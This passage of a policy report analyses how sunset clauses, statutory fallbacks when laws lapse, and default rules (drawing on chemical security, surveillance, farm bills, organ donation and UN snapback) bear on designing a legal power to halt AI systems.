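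Renewal sometimes brought changes. In a small sample that Baugus and Bose describe as nonscientific, seven of fifteen reviews led to renewal with significant changes or recommendations, and five to renewal without them. Maryland abolished its separate board for electrologists, who remove hair with an electric current, and moved its work to a committee of the nursing board.

The evidence on whether sunset reviews save money is mixed. A Nevada study cited by Baugus and Bose estimated that Texas's reviews saved about $784 million over 27 years and cost about $29 million. But a 2009 dissertation by Jonathan Waller found no statistically significant difference in spending between states with and without sunset laws. By 2010 five states had repealed their sunset laws. Gersen reports that the reviews required heavy administrative work and that people saw few benefits.

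*An Iridescent Sunset* (Quandt and Jones, 2026) makes a much larger claim. It compares changes in adopting states with changes elsewhere and estimates that sunset provisions raised economic output per person by 59.8%. An effect of that size is hard to believe for a procedural reform. In the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, Quandt gives an average of about 27% and says it shrinks when he leaves out poorly matched states. When the researchers compared each state with a weighted blend of similar states, only Tennessee showed a robust gain, of about $3,000 per person. *New Research*, published by Quandt's employer, the Cicero Institute, points to Tennessee's unusually strict design, under which administrative rules expire within a year unless the legislature renews them.

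None of this evidence concerns the kind of power a government would need over AI. The state reviews mostly covered licensing boards and agencies, where a mistaken termination is seldom urgent. A termination rate also shows only how often legislators let something end, and they may have ended the wrong things.

### The Coronavirus Act 2020

Britain's Coronavirus Act is a closer comparison because it gave ministers emergency powers. Parliament passed it within a week in March 2020. Most of its temporary provisions were to expire after two years, and the House of Commons had to vote every six months on whether to keep them. If the Commons had voted no, ministers would have had to end them within 21 days.

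The Commons approved continuation by 330 votes to 24 in September 2020, by 484 to 76 in March 2021, and without a formal vote in October 2021. Members of Parliament had to accept or reject the temporary provisions as a package, so anyone who objected to one power could vote against it only by also voting against sick pay changes and remote court hearings. Ministers, however, could end individual provisions early, which they did, or extend them by up to six months.

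Most of the remaining temporary powers expired under the time limit in March 2022, though ministers extended a few, including some affecting courts and sick pay, until September. The votes kept the powers under scrutiny but never removed one. The government could still impose a lockdown after the powers expired, because the main restrictions in England had rested on the older Act of 1984.

### Reviews and sunsets in AI law

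AI statutes rely more on reviews than on expiry dates. Article 112 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the European Commission to consider each year whether to change the lists of high-risk uses and prohibited practices. It must evaluate the Act as a whole by August 2029 and every four years after that. The Act remains in force even if the Commission reports late or finds faults, and most changes need new legislation.

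The Commission can act sooner on some matters because Article 97 gives it power for five years to amend certain parts of the Act by itself, including the computing threshold used to identify the most powerful models. The period renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects, so legislators have a regular chance to withdraw the power, but it does not lapse through neglect.

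California's SB 53, its 2025 frontier AI safety law, requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions of frontier models and developers, but only the legislature can adopt the changes. The definitions need reviewing because a threshold meant for a few exceptional models will eventually catch many ordinary ones, as Dickinson and Frazier (2025) point out in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*. SB 53 also contains a sunrise condition, under which its plan for a public computing cluster takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

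AI bills also contain sunsets, sometimes on permissions. The SANDBOX Act, introduced in Congress in September 2025, would let AI companies seek two-year waivers from federal rules, renewable for up to ten years in total. When a waiver lapses, the rules apply again, so the company has to make the case for renewing it.

Dickinson and Frazier want any AI statute that passes to include sunset, sunrise and review provisions, though they would prefer legislators to leave most problems to the courts. They think a law should "earn renewal with evidence". That requirement suits a paperwork rule better than a power to halt AI systems, because the best evidence that such a power is needed may be the emergency it was meant to stop.

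Reviews also have an uneven record. Frazier reports that nine US federal agencies examined more than 1,300 regulations between 2001 and 2006 but changed very few. A later study of hundreds of reviews by 22 agencies found that the agencies had revised, clarified or removed text in 90% of cases. In *The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets*, Manns (2025) proposes regular cost-benefit reviews of major regulations, to be tested in a pilot study before the whole executive branch adopts them.

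### How much can change before the date arrives

Kysar cites an early paper by Fagan for the rule that sunsets should be shorter when change is faster or uncertainty is greater, but that this must be weighed against the burden of repeated legislation. Frazier suggests two years for AI laws. If the length of task that AI systems can complete, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, doubles every four months, it will double six times before a two-year sunset. Systems that could complete a one-hour task when the law passed could then complete a 64-hour task when it expired.

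| Time until expiry or review | Growth if task length doubles every four months | Growth if it doubles every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| One year | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| Two years | 64 times | 11 times |
| Four years | 4,096 times | 116 times |

These figures are extrapolations, and the trend may slow or break. Task length is also only one measure of capability, and a system that can do tasks 64 times as long is not 64 times as dangerous. Even so, at either pace, each four-yearly evaluation under the AI Act would examine a very different technology from the last. If legislators gathered their evidence six months before a vote, task length would have grown by a factor of 2.8 by the time they voted, on the faster trend.

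Shortening every sunset would keep restrictions closer to the technology, but it would also create more occasions for the power to halt AI systems to lapse. Drafters can avoid this by setting different schedules for different parts of a law. An individual halt order might expire after a few weeks unless the regulator justifies it again, and the regulator might update thresholds every year, while the underlying power stays in force until the legislature repeals it. The drawback, which Gerry identified, is that in the American system a president or a single house of Congress could then block the repeal of a badly drafted power.

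## What has happened when statutory fallbacks lapsed?

A power can lapse even when most members of Congress want to keep it, because both houses have to pass a renewal by a fixed date. The effect depends largely on the statutory fallback, which is the legal power or older rule that remains available when the main arrangement expires. Some American powers have lapsed with nothing comparable to replace them. In other cases, presidents relied on another statute, an older law came back into force, or a savings clause kept existing orders or investigations going after the underlying power expired.

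| What remained | Power | When it lapsed | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing comparable | Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards | July 2023 | Apparently still lapsed |
| Nothing comparable | Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | September 2025, January 2026 | In force until 11 December 2026 |
| A substitute | Export Administration Act | 1990, 1994, 2001 | Replaced in 2018 by a law with no expiry date |
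| An older rule | Farm bill price supports | 2012, 2013 | Older rule suspended until 2031 |
| A savings clause | Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act | March 2020 | Lapsed |
| A savings clause | Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act | June 2026 | Lapsed, but existing orders run until March 2027 |
| A few permanent sections | Defense Production Act | 1990, September 2025 | Unclear for the temporary powers |

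### Chemical plants and cyber threats

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards required companies that held dangerous chemicals to report them and to protect them from theft and attack. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) inspected the sites and vetted the people who worked there. Its authority expired on 28 July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 for an extension, but Senator Rand Paul objected when colleagues tried to pass it without a full debate. He wanted to add a measure on duplicate federal programmes. The Senate then left for its summer recess without passing the extension.

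When the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) lapsed, CISA told about 3,300 high-risk facilities that the rules no longer bound them, Bulk Transporter reported. The agency could not demand reports, inspect sites or make companies carry out their security plans, according to its *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. Each month of the lapse meant 160 missed inspections and 9,000 names not checked for terrorist links, according to CISA averages reproduced in Chemical Facility Security News' *CFATS Lapse Impacts* (2023). If those averages had continued, the totals by December 2026 would be about 6,400 inspections and 360,000 names. Nobody knows how much harm those inspections and checks would have prevented.

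CISA could still encourage companies to keep up their precautions. But four months into the lapse, Murray, then the CISA official in charge of chemical security, wrote in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* that the country had no regulatory programme for it for the first time in 15 years. The agency has since archived its pages on the programme. The programme lapsed despite support from the industry it regulated. A trade association of chemical manufacturers had urged senators to pass the extension.

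The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits when they share cyber threat information with the government and each other. It expired on 30 September 2025, just before a government shutdown. Congress revived it on 12 November in the bill that ended the shutdown, let it lapse again for a few days at the end of January 2026, and renewed it in February. A stopgap funding law signed on 2 September extended it to 11 December 2026. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked a longer renewal because he wants changes to protect free speech, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

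Officials lost little direct power in these gaps, because the Act relies on voluntary cooperation. Companies could still share information, but Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* warned that the Act's protections would not cover exchanges after 30 September. According to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September*, the 2025 lapse seems to have had limited practical effect. Short renewals create another problem. Cybersecurity Dive noted in November 2025 that companies that had stopped sharing might not start again for a law with two months left to run.

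The February renewal applied retroactively from the original expiry date, as *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* explains. Companies that had risked sharing warnings during the gap therefore gained protection, but the renewal could not recover any warnings that more cautious companies had never sent.

Another lapse would affect more than the one in 2025 did. Partly in response to advances in AI, the Treasury has set up Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse in which companies and agencies look for software vulnerabilities and fix them quickly. Industry groups say the administration considers Gold Eagle dependent on the Act's protections. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act to 2035, but that the Senate had not begun debating its own version when 35 business associations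 wrote in support of the extension on 1 November.

### Export controls under emergency powers

The Export Administration Act of 1979 let the US government require licences for exports of goods and technology with military uses. It expired on 30 September 1990, while Congress was finishing a replacement. President George H. W. Bush declared a national emergency and kept the existing regulations in force under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. He then vetoed the replacement because it would have forced him to impose certain sanctions. Congress revived the old statute in 1993 and 2000, but each revival soon expired. Members who wanted easier exports and members who wanted tighter security could not agree on a lasting law. The Senate passed one by 85 to 14 in September 2001, but the House never voted on it.

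Presidents therefore ran export controls on emergency powers for about 26 of the 28 years before the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Companies still needed licences, but the emergency powers were weaker than the lapsed statute. Maximum penalties were lower until Congress raised them in 2007. Enforcement agents lost the police powers that the statute had given them and had to rely on being appointed special deputy marshals. A research group sued for licensing records, arguing that the confidentiality rule had expired with the statute, and the government did not win that argument on appeal until 2003. The 2018 Act has no expiry date, so the export controls that officials used against Anthropic in June 2026 no longer depend on a president renewing an emergency every year.

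A court can also narrow the statute used as a substitute. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that President Trump had based on the same emergency statute. In late November his trade representative proposed to recreate much of the tariff system under the Trade Act of 1974, which requires an investigation, findings and public comment. Hunton's *USTR's New Proposed Section 301 Tariffs Effectively Recreate IEEPA Tariffs* argues that these requirements give the new tariffs a more durable legal basis. The ruling did not concern export controls, but a government that planned to halt AI systems under a statute written for another purpose would run a similar risk. The emergency statute also applies only to dealings in which a foreign country or national has an interest, so it would be of little use against an American company serving American customers.

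### Farm bills and the laws of 1938 and 1949

Congress usually passes a farm bill about every five years. Each one suspends price-support laws from 1938 and 1949 without repealing them, so if a farm bill expires, the older laws apply again from the start of each crop's next season, or from 1 January for milk. These laws tie support to farmers' purchasing power between 1910 and 1914. In 2012 they would have required the Department of Agriculture to support milk at roughly twice its market price, but would not have guaranteed any support for soybeans, now one of the country's largest crops.

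The 2008 farm bill expired on 30 September 2012, after House leaders declined to hold a vote on a successor that divided their party, mainly over food aid. Congress extended it on 1 January 2013, before the Department of Agriculture had to start buying dairy products at the prices set by older laws. The extension ran out that September, and a new farm bill followed in February 2014. During both gaps, the older laws covered only some of what had expired. For example, the department could not enrol new land in its main scheme for taking fragile farmland out of production, because no earlier law authorised it to.

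A 2025 budget law suspended the old price supports through 2031. Other parts of the farm bill have no older rule to fall back on and come up for renewal on 11 December 2026, according to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026).

### Surveillance orders that outlive the law

Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act let the FBI ask a secret court for business records relevant to a national security investigation. It expired on 15 March 2020. The House had passed a renewal that month, and the Senate passed an amended version in May, but President Trump threatened a veto and the House abandoned its vote. Under a 2006 savings clause, the FBI could still use section 215 for investigations that began, or offences that occurred, before the expiry date. For other investigations, it had to rely on a 1998 law that covers only a few kinds of business, including hotels, storage companies and vehicle rental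 firms. Congress did not restore the wider power when it renewed other surveillance law in 2024, so the savings clause helps the FBI less each year as the old investigations close.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act had a stronger clause. The section let agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies under procedures that a court approved once a year, without a separate order for each target. It was due to expire in April 2026, and Congress twice extended it for a few weeks while members argued over whether the FBI should need a warrant to search the results for Americans' messages. Grayer, Kim and DeChalus (2026), in *FISA*, report that negotiators were close to another extension when President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official with no evident national security experience, as acting director of national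 intelligence. Democrats withdrew their support, the House rejected the extension by 218 votes to 198, and the section expired on 12 June.

Collection continued after Section 702 lapsed because the savings clause keeps every order and directive in effect until its own expiry date, and the court had signed a one-year order on 17 March. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that, under the clause, the court can still supervise the programme and compel companies to comply, while companies can still challenge directives and are still protected from lawsuits if they obey. A company that refuses risks a fine of $250,000 a day, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026).

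Even so, nobody could be sure in advance that the clause would work. Phone and internet companies had warned that they could not be expected to bear the legal risk after an expiry. Shutt's *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves* reports that Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Judiciary Committee, predicted litigation and a real possibility that collection would stop for a time. In the government's favor, the surveillance court had ruled in 2008 that similar wording in an earlier, expired law kept its directives in force and let the court enforce them. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that by November 2026 Jay Clayton, who had replaced Pulte in July, had testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection.

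The clause also took the pressure off Congress. A month after the lapse, Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reported that legislators were in no hurry to act. Pulte's departure removed the Democrats' main stated objection, but by then Trump was demanding that any renewal come with his elections bill. In late November, senior senators disagreed about whether renewal was possible before the new year. The effective deadline is now 17 March 2027, when the court's order expires.

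After that, the government would generally need a separate order for each target under Title I of the same act, which has no sunset. To get one, officials would have to show probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent. Supporters of a lapse consider this the proper route for urgent cases (*FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday*, Homeland Security News Wire, 2026). The programme would be very different, though, because section 702 covers hundreds of thousands of people a year and agencies could not apply to the court for each of them.

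### The Defense Production Act's uncertain autumn

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president finance important industries and put government orders ahead of other customers' orders. Most of it expired on 30 September 2025 amid a debate about how far the powers should extend, as Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* explains. Agencies then lacked clear authority to give new orders priority until Congress revived the Act in November. A defence law in December extended it to 30 September 2026.

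Four sections of the Defense Production Act never lapsed because they have no expiration date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). They include the government's power to review foreign investments and legal protection for companies that break other contracts to comply with the Act. Congress had decided that these provisions were too important, or too awkward to interrupt, to depend on each renewal.

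The status of the temporary powers after September 2026 is less clear. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a bill to extend them by five years. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that in late October the administration was still directing money under the Act to energy projects, including a gas pipeline. That spending does not show whether the powers were extended, because the Act lets the government carry out commitments made before its powers expire.

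The Act's history gives a rough idea of how often renewals fail. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 reauthorisations since 1950 and at least two lapses in the past 40 years, one lasting about ten months and the other less than two months. Two failures in 55 attempts would mean that each renewal succeeds about 96% of the time, and that a power has about an 83% chance of surviving five renewals without a gap. The earlier example, which assumed a 90% chance each time, gave 59%. But the Act has the support of defence contractors and both parties, and many of its renewals were brief extensions, which brought the next deadline closer.

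### Drafting a halting power for a lapse

Giving each halt order its own expiry date also protects it if the power behind it lapses. Otherwise a developer could restart a halted system the day after the sunset without meeting any restart conditions. Section 702 offers tested wording for preserving both the orders and the court's power to enforce them. The orders would still need to end eventually, because a savings clause preserves mistaken halts too. The surveillance court's March order illustrates this risk. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, the order reportedly found serious problems with the FBI's searches, yet the programme continued under it, and two senators complained in October that the administration had missed the legal deadline for publishing the ruling.

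A savings clause also needs the right scope. One that covered only investigations already under way, like section 215's, would not help against a model released after the lapse. Even a clause as broad as section 702's becomes less useful with time. The last order under that section ends about nine months after the section expires. On the faster of the two trends considered earlier, the length of tasks AI systems can complete would grow almost fivefold in that time, and an order naming one model might have little effect on the models people were using by then. Drafters could extend each order to later versions trained from the same weights, but it would still not cover new models from other developers.

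Duties to preserve evidence should outlast both the statutory power and the orders issued under it. Otherwise a developer could delete a halted model's weights and logs during a lapse. Protection from lawsuits should also continue, because customers might otherwise sue a cloud company that kept a model offline after the sunset. Phone companies raised the same worry about section 702.

Officials must be able to use the fallback at short notice and on the necessary scale. A week before section 702 expired, Grassley and Senator Tom Cotton asked the government to identify the targets it might lose, find other ways to collect the same intelligence and, if necessary, draft an executive order to fill the gap. An AI regulator could prepare a similar list every year, showing which of its orders it could reissue under another law, what evidence that law would require and how long a court would take.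 It could also check the other law's penalties, investigative powers and confidentiality rules, since the export control record suggests that a substitute may keep the main prohibition but lose the means of enforcing it.

Staff and records need funding that continues if the halting power lapses. Inspectors who lose their authority to inspect will find other work, and a regulator that loses its evaluators for a year may be unable to use a renewed power immediately. A legislature could permanently fund testing, record-keeping and voluntary cooperation, and put a sunset only on the power to compel. Drafters must also keep the dates in the statute consistent. When Congress extended section 702 in April 2026, it had to amend the repeal date and the savings provisions separately.

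The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act and the Defense Production Act both lapsed on the last day of the fiscal year, when a dispute over government funding held up other legislation. Setting an AI power to expire in a quieter month would keep it out of such disputes, but might also make it harder to renew. Congress has renewed most of these powers through funding and defence bills, because members who would let a single programme lapse are reluctant to shut down the government.

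### How far the comparison holds

Most of these powers supported continuous, routine work, so the harm from a gap built up gradually through missed inspections or unsent warnings. Officials might use a power to halt AI systems only once in several years. A six-week gap, like the one in cyber information-sharing in 2025, would then do no harm unless it coincided with a release they needed to halt. The mild results of short lapses are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a power to halt AI systems lapsed.

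AI developers may also have different interests from the companies regulated by these laws. Chemical manufacturers wanted their security programme renewed, and business associations have lobbied for the information-sharing law because it protects them. AI developers might welcome a halting power that restrained reckless competitors, or they might be glad to see it expire. Their reaction would affect both the chance of renewal and how many kept up their precautions in the meantime. Inspectors could return to a chemical plant that had dropped its precautions, but model weights published during a gap would be out of the developer's control.

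## How does the rule that applies when nobody acts shape the outcome?

The American chemical security programme ended in 2023 without anyone voting to end it, because its statute made expiry the default rule, the rule that applies when no one with the power to decide acts. Anyone drafting a law on halting AI systems must also choose default rules, including whether a developer may release a model while the regulator is still studying it and whether a halted system restarts if nobody renews the order. Most research on defaults concerns individuals, and only part of it applies to institutions.

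### Pension plans and organ donors

In a well-known 2001 study of retirement saving, Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found that employees were 50% more likely to join a savings plan when their employer enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, as summarized in *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019).

Two years later, Johnson and Goldstein, in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, reported an online experiment on organ donation. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed to be donors. When they had to opt out, 82% remained donors. A third group had to choose without a default, and 79% agreed, so the opt-in rule had left out many people who were willing to donate. In the European countries Johnson and Goldstein compared, consent ranged from 4% to 28% under opt-in rules and from 86% to almost 100% under opt-out rules.

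Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. On yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised its uptake by an average of 27 percentage points. The results varied widely. Ten datasets showed no significant effect, and in two the default had the opposite effect. Defaults had more influence when people saw the default option as a recommendation, or as something they already had and would be giving up.

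Researchers disagree about how far published studies exaggerate the effects of defaults. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for missing studies and found that, if anything, large effects were under-reported, though they warned that their test is unreliable when results vary so much. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed a larger collection of "nudges", which are changes in how a choice is presented. In the category that includes defaults, their correction cut the average effect from 0.58 standard deviations to 0.12, and the evidence was inconclusive on whether the true average was above zero. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that this kind of correction assumes that true effects are spread symmetrically around their average. Under that assumption, an average near zero implies that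 many nudges backfired and were never published. The same data would also fit if most nudges did a little good and a few did a lot. In either case, the average is a poor guide to the effect of a particular default.

The effects of defaults also shrink with time. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) followed about 118,000 employees at nine firms that had introduced automatic enrolment, automatic increases in contributions, or both. Extrapolating from the first year suggested that these policies raised saving by 2.6% of income, but the long-run figure was 0.6%. Employees who had not been automatically enrolled caught up on their own, and many workers withdrew their savings when they changed jobs. Among employees still at the five firms with automatic increases when the first increase was due, only 40% accepted it.

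With organ donation, a second decision-maker, the family, can undo the default. England and the Netherlands both moved to opt-out rules in 2020, but doctors still consult the family. *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation* (Jansen, Wind and colleagues, 2026) found that fewer than half of families agreed to donation when the dead person's consent was only presumed. Family consent in England fell from 69% in 2020 to 57% in 2025. According to a government-commissioned evaluation, the new law was unlikely to have caused the fall. Still, the law did not deliver the increase its supporters expected.

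A default can also change behaviour that it was not meant to affect. *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* (Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues, 2025) compared six countries that switched to opt-out organ donation with 18 that kept opt-in. Donations after death rose by 7%, which was not statistically significant, while donations by living people fell by 29%. The paper's experiments suggest that living donations fell partly because people who hear about an opt-out rule assume that the organ shortage is over.

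### Why legislatures are different

An employee can opt out of a pension plan on their own in a few minutes. Those who stay with the default do so because they are busy or because they assume that someone has chosen sensibly for them. Legislators usually know that a deadline is coming, and they have staff to advise them. *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) reports four experiments in which defaults that automatically selected a desired action had more influence when people had to decide quickly. When people had more time, the advantage was trivial or absent. On that evidence, a default should barely affect a legislature that debates for months.

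The chemical security programme lapsed despite near-unanimous support in the House, and nobody had taken its expiry date as a recommendation to end it. Legislatures fail to act mainly because many people have to agree and time for debate is short, so a default can determine the outcome even when almost every member dislikes it. The 27-point average effect of defaults in studies of individuals can't be used to estimate the size of the effect in legislatures.

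The organ donation results are more useful as an analogy, because regulators also share decisions with others. A rule that keeps a model off the market until officials approve it will achieve little if they approve every application without reading it, or if a court routinely overturns their refusals. The public might also assume that a system is safe because the law requires approval, and outside researchers might then test it less.

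### Who writes the proposal

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) shows how a default gives bargaining power to the person who drafts the alternative to it. In the paper, an official called the setter, such as a school superintendent, wants to spend as much as possible. The setter proposes a budget, which voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, spending returns to a level fixed by law.

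The same model can describe a vote on AI powers. Suppose a regulator's power over AI systems is measured from 0, meaning none, to 100, meaning the widest powers anyone proposes. The median legislator, with half the others on either side, wants 50. A committee chair controls which bill reaches the floor and wants 100. Each legislator votes for the bill unless the default is closer to their own ideal.

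The dividing line between supporters and opponents lies halfway between the default, d, and the bill, p. Legislators whose ideal is at or above (d + p)/2 vote for the bill. The chair therefore needs this midpoint to be no higher than 50, and the largest bill that can pass is

p = 2 × 50 − d = 100 − d.

If the existing powers expire completely, d is 0 and the chair can get 100. The median legislator accepts because 0 and 100 are both 50 away from their ideal. If a permanent law guarantees powers at 40, the chair can get only 60, because a bill at 61 would be 11 away from the median legislator's ideal, while the default is 10 away. A default of 50 leaves the chair with 50. If the default is above 50, no bill the chair prefers to it can pass, so a default of 70 remains in force.

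These exact figures depend on legislators disliking an excess as much as an equal shortfall. Without assuming this, Romer and Rosenthal show that when the default is below the median voter's ideal, lowering it never leaves the setter with less. A setter with a more modest goal doesn't need all this power. For example, a chair who wanted only 80 would propose 80 when the default was 0.

Romer and Rosenthal applied the argument to sunset bills that Congress was considering at the time. If most members cannot accept an agency's budget falling to zero, the threat of zero strengthens whoever writes the renewal. Romer and Rosenthal thought a fallback budget above zero would control spending better. The same reasoning gives opponents of broad AI powers a reason to support a modest permanent law, since it would weaken the chair's threat.

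A very strict default has the opposite effect. Suppose the law stops all frontier AI development unless legislators pass conditions for it, so the default is 100. If a chair who wants no restrictions drafts the bill, a bill at 0 passes, because the median legislator, at 50, is as far from a total stop as from no restrictions. With a default of 60, the chair could get no lower than 40. People who favour tight control could therefore end up with weaker rules by insisting on the harshest default if their opponents control the agenda.

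Before 1987, Oregon school districts that could not get voters to approve a budget often had to fall back on very low or even zero spending. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed them at least the previous year's budget, not adjusted for inflation. In *The twilight of the setter?*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found that the guarantee sharply limited school boards' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

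The model allows one proposal on one issue, with no amendments, and assumes the setter knows exactly what everyone wants. Rosenthal himself wrote in *The Setter Model* (2012) that it puts "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) lets the setter make a series of proposals, each tailored to whatever the previous vote left in place. When policies can vary in many ways, the setter in that model gets her favourite outcome whatever the initial default. A moderate fallback therefore protects legislators less if the same setter can keep returning with new bills, and legislators would also need the right to offer bills of their own.

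### How often a halt survives inaction

The default affects the outcome even when nobody bargains over it. Suppose a body has a 30% chance of acting by a deadline because its members are busy or divided. A halt that expires unless the body renews it would continue 30% of the time when the body wants to keep it, while a halt that lasts until the body lifts it would continue 70% of the time when the body wants to end it.

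Each figure describes a different failure. A halt that lasted until lifted would certainly have survived in the first case, and a halt with an expiry date would certainly have ended in the second. Over repeated deadlines, the first figure falls much faster in proportion than the second. If each attempt is independent, a halt the body wants to keep has a 2.7% chance of surviving three renewals, while one it wants to end has a 34% chance of surviving three attempts to lift it.

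### Iran and the reversed veto

The United Nations Security Council adopted an unusual default when it endorsed the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. New sanctions normally need nine of fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members. Under that rule, Russia or China could have vetoed any attempt to restore the sanctions once the Council had lifted them.

Resolution 2231 avoided this by changing what the Council had to vote on. Any state that took part in the agreement could notify the Council that Iran was seriously failing to keep its promises. The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If it did not, the earlier sanctions returned automatically, a process diplomats called snapback. Britain, France or the United States could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing that resolution, and Russia and China could not use their vetoes to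 prevent it.

Britain, France and Germany triggered the process on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, a resolution to continue the relief won four votes, with nine against and two abstentions. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also won only four votes a week later, and the sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time. The default was decisive because a single Russian or Chinese veto would have blocked new sanctions, even if all nine countries that had voted against relief had supported them.

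The three governments also had to act before the snapback power itself expired on 18 October. They had offered to postpone that date if Iran returned to talks with the United States, let inspectors back in and accounted for its enriched uranium, but no deal followed. If an AI regulator's power to halt a system were about to expire, the regulator could face the same pressure to issue an order before the evidence was complete.

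Snapback also depended on agreement about who could trigger it. The United States tried in August 2020, two years after leaving the nuclear agreement. Most Council members said the United States was no longer a participant, and the Council took no action. In 2025 Russia, China and Iran called the European use of snapback illegal and refused to recognise the restored sanctions. The default changed the legal position without the consent of Russia or China, but it could not make them enforce the sanctions.

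An AI law could use the same reversed vote for restarts. A regulator might let a halted system run again on the condition that, if a named inspector reports a breach, the system must stop again after 30 days unless the regulator votes to keep it running. Members of the regulator who wanted to protect the developer would then need a majority. Thirty days would be too long if the system was causing immediate harm, so the inspector would also need the power to suspend it in the meantime.

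### American emergencies that rarely end

The default against emergency powers in the National Emergencies Act of 1976 appears stronger than it has been in practice. An emergency ends after a year unless the president tells Congress and publishes a notice that it will continue. Presidents have renewed the emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 for more than four decades, and dozens of others are in force.

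The expiry date achieves little because the president, who wants the power, can renew it alone. Renewal takes only a signature and a published notice, with no vote or new court finding. By contrast, section 702 surveillance powers, which both houses had to renew, expired in June 2026 even though many members wanted to keep them. Both laws made expiry the default, but they differed in how many people had to agree to prevent it.

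The National Emergencies Act of 1976 originally let Congress end an emergency by a majority vote of both houses, without the president's signature. *INS v. Chadha* (1983) concerned a similar device in immigration law. The House had voted by itself to cancel a decision that let Jagdish Chadha, whose student visa had expired, stay in the United States. The Supreme Court ruled that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president. Congress amended the Act in 1985 to fit the ruling, so a president can now veto a resolution that ends an emergency.

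In 2019 majorities in both houses voted to end President Trump's emergency on the Mexican border, by 245 to 182 in the House and 59 to 41 in the Senate. Trump vetoed the resolution. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override him, well short of the two-thirds needed, and the emergency continued. Under the original National Emergencies Act, the first two votes would have ended it. Congress ended the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, but President Biden signed that resolution and had already planned to end it that May.

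If an AI regulator can extend its own halt by signing a notice, the halt may last until the regulator chooses to lift it, even if it has an expiry date. Drafters who want a real review could require new evidence at each renewal or give the decision to someone else. In the United States, they could not let Congress cancel a halt by a vote of both houses alone, because *Chadha* rules that out.

### Four defaults for AI systems

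A law can set one default for the release of an AI system and another for what happens after a halt.

| Default | Result if the regulator does nothing | Mistake caused by inaction | Who has to press for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release unless stopped | The system goes on the market | A dangerous system reaches users | Regulator |
| Release only if approved | The system stays off the market | Users lose a safe system | Developer |
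| Halt expires | The system may resume | A dangerous system restarts | Regulator |
| Halt lasts until lifted | The system stays off | A safe system remains halted | Developer |

In the earlier option-value example, a good system brings a benefit of 10 in a period and a bad one causes a loss of 30. Suppose the regulator never makes a wrong decision but has only a 30% chance of deciding in time. If 20% of systems are bad, "release unless stopped" loses an average of 0.7 × 0.2 × 30 = 4.2 because bad systems stay in use, while "release only if approved" loses 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 = 5.6 because good systems are held back. The losses are equal when 25% of systems are bad, and requiring approval is better above that. Both losses grow in proportion to the chance that the regulator fails to decide in time, so a slower regulator makes the choice of default more important without changing which default is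 better.

The same calculation applies to a halt, but a halted system is more likely to be bad, because officials presumably had some reason to stop it. If half of all halted systems are bad, the loss is 10.5 when halts expire and 3.5 when they last until lifted. A legislature could therefore sensibly allow release unless officials stop it, and still make halts last until officials lift them. US law treats trials of new drugs roughly this way. A company may start testing a drug on people 30 days after it applies, unless the Food and Drug Administration objects. If the agency puts the trial on hold, the company must wait for permission to resume. The company also needs approval before it can sell the drug.

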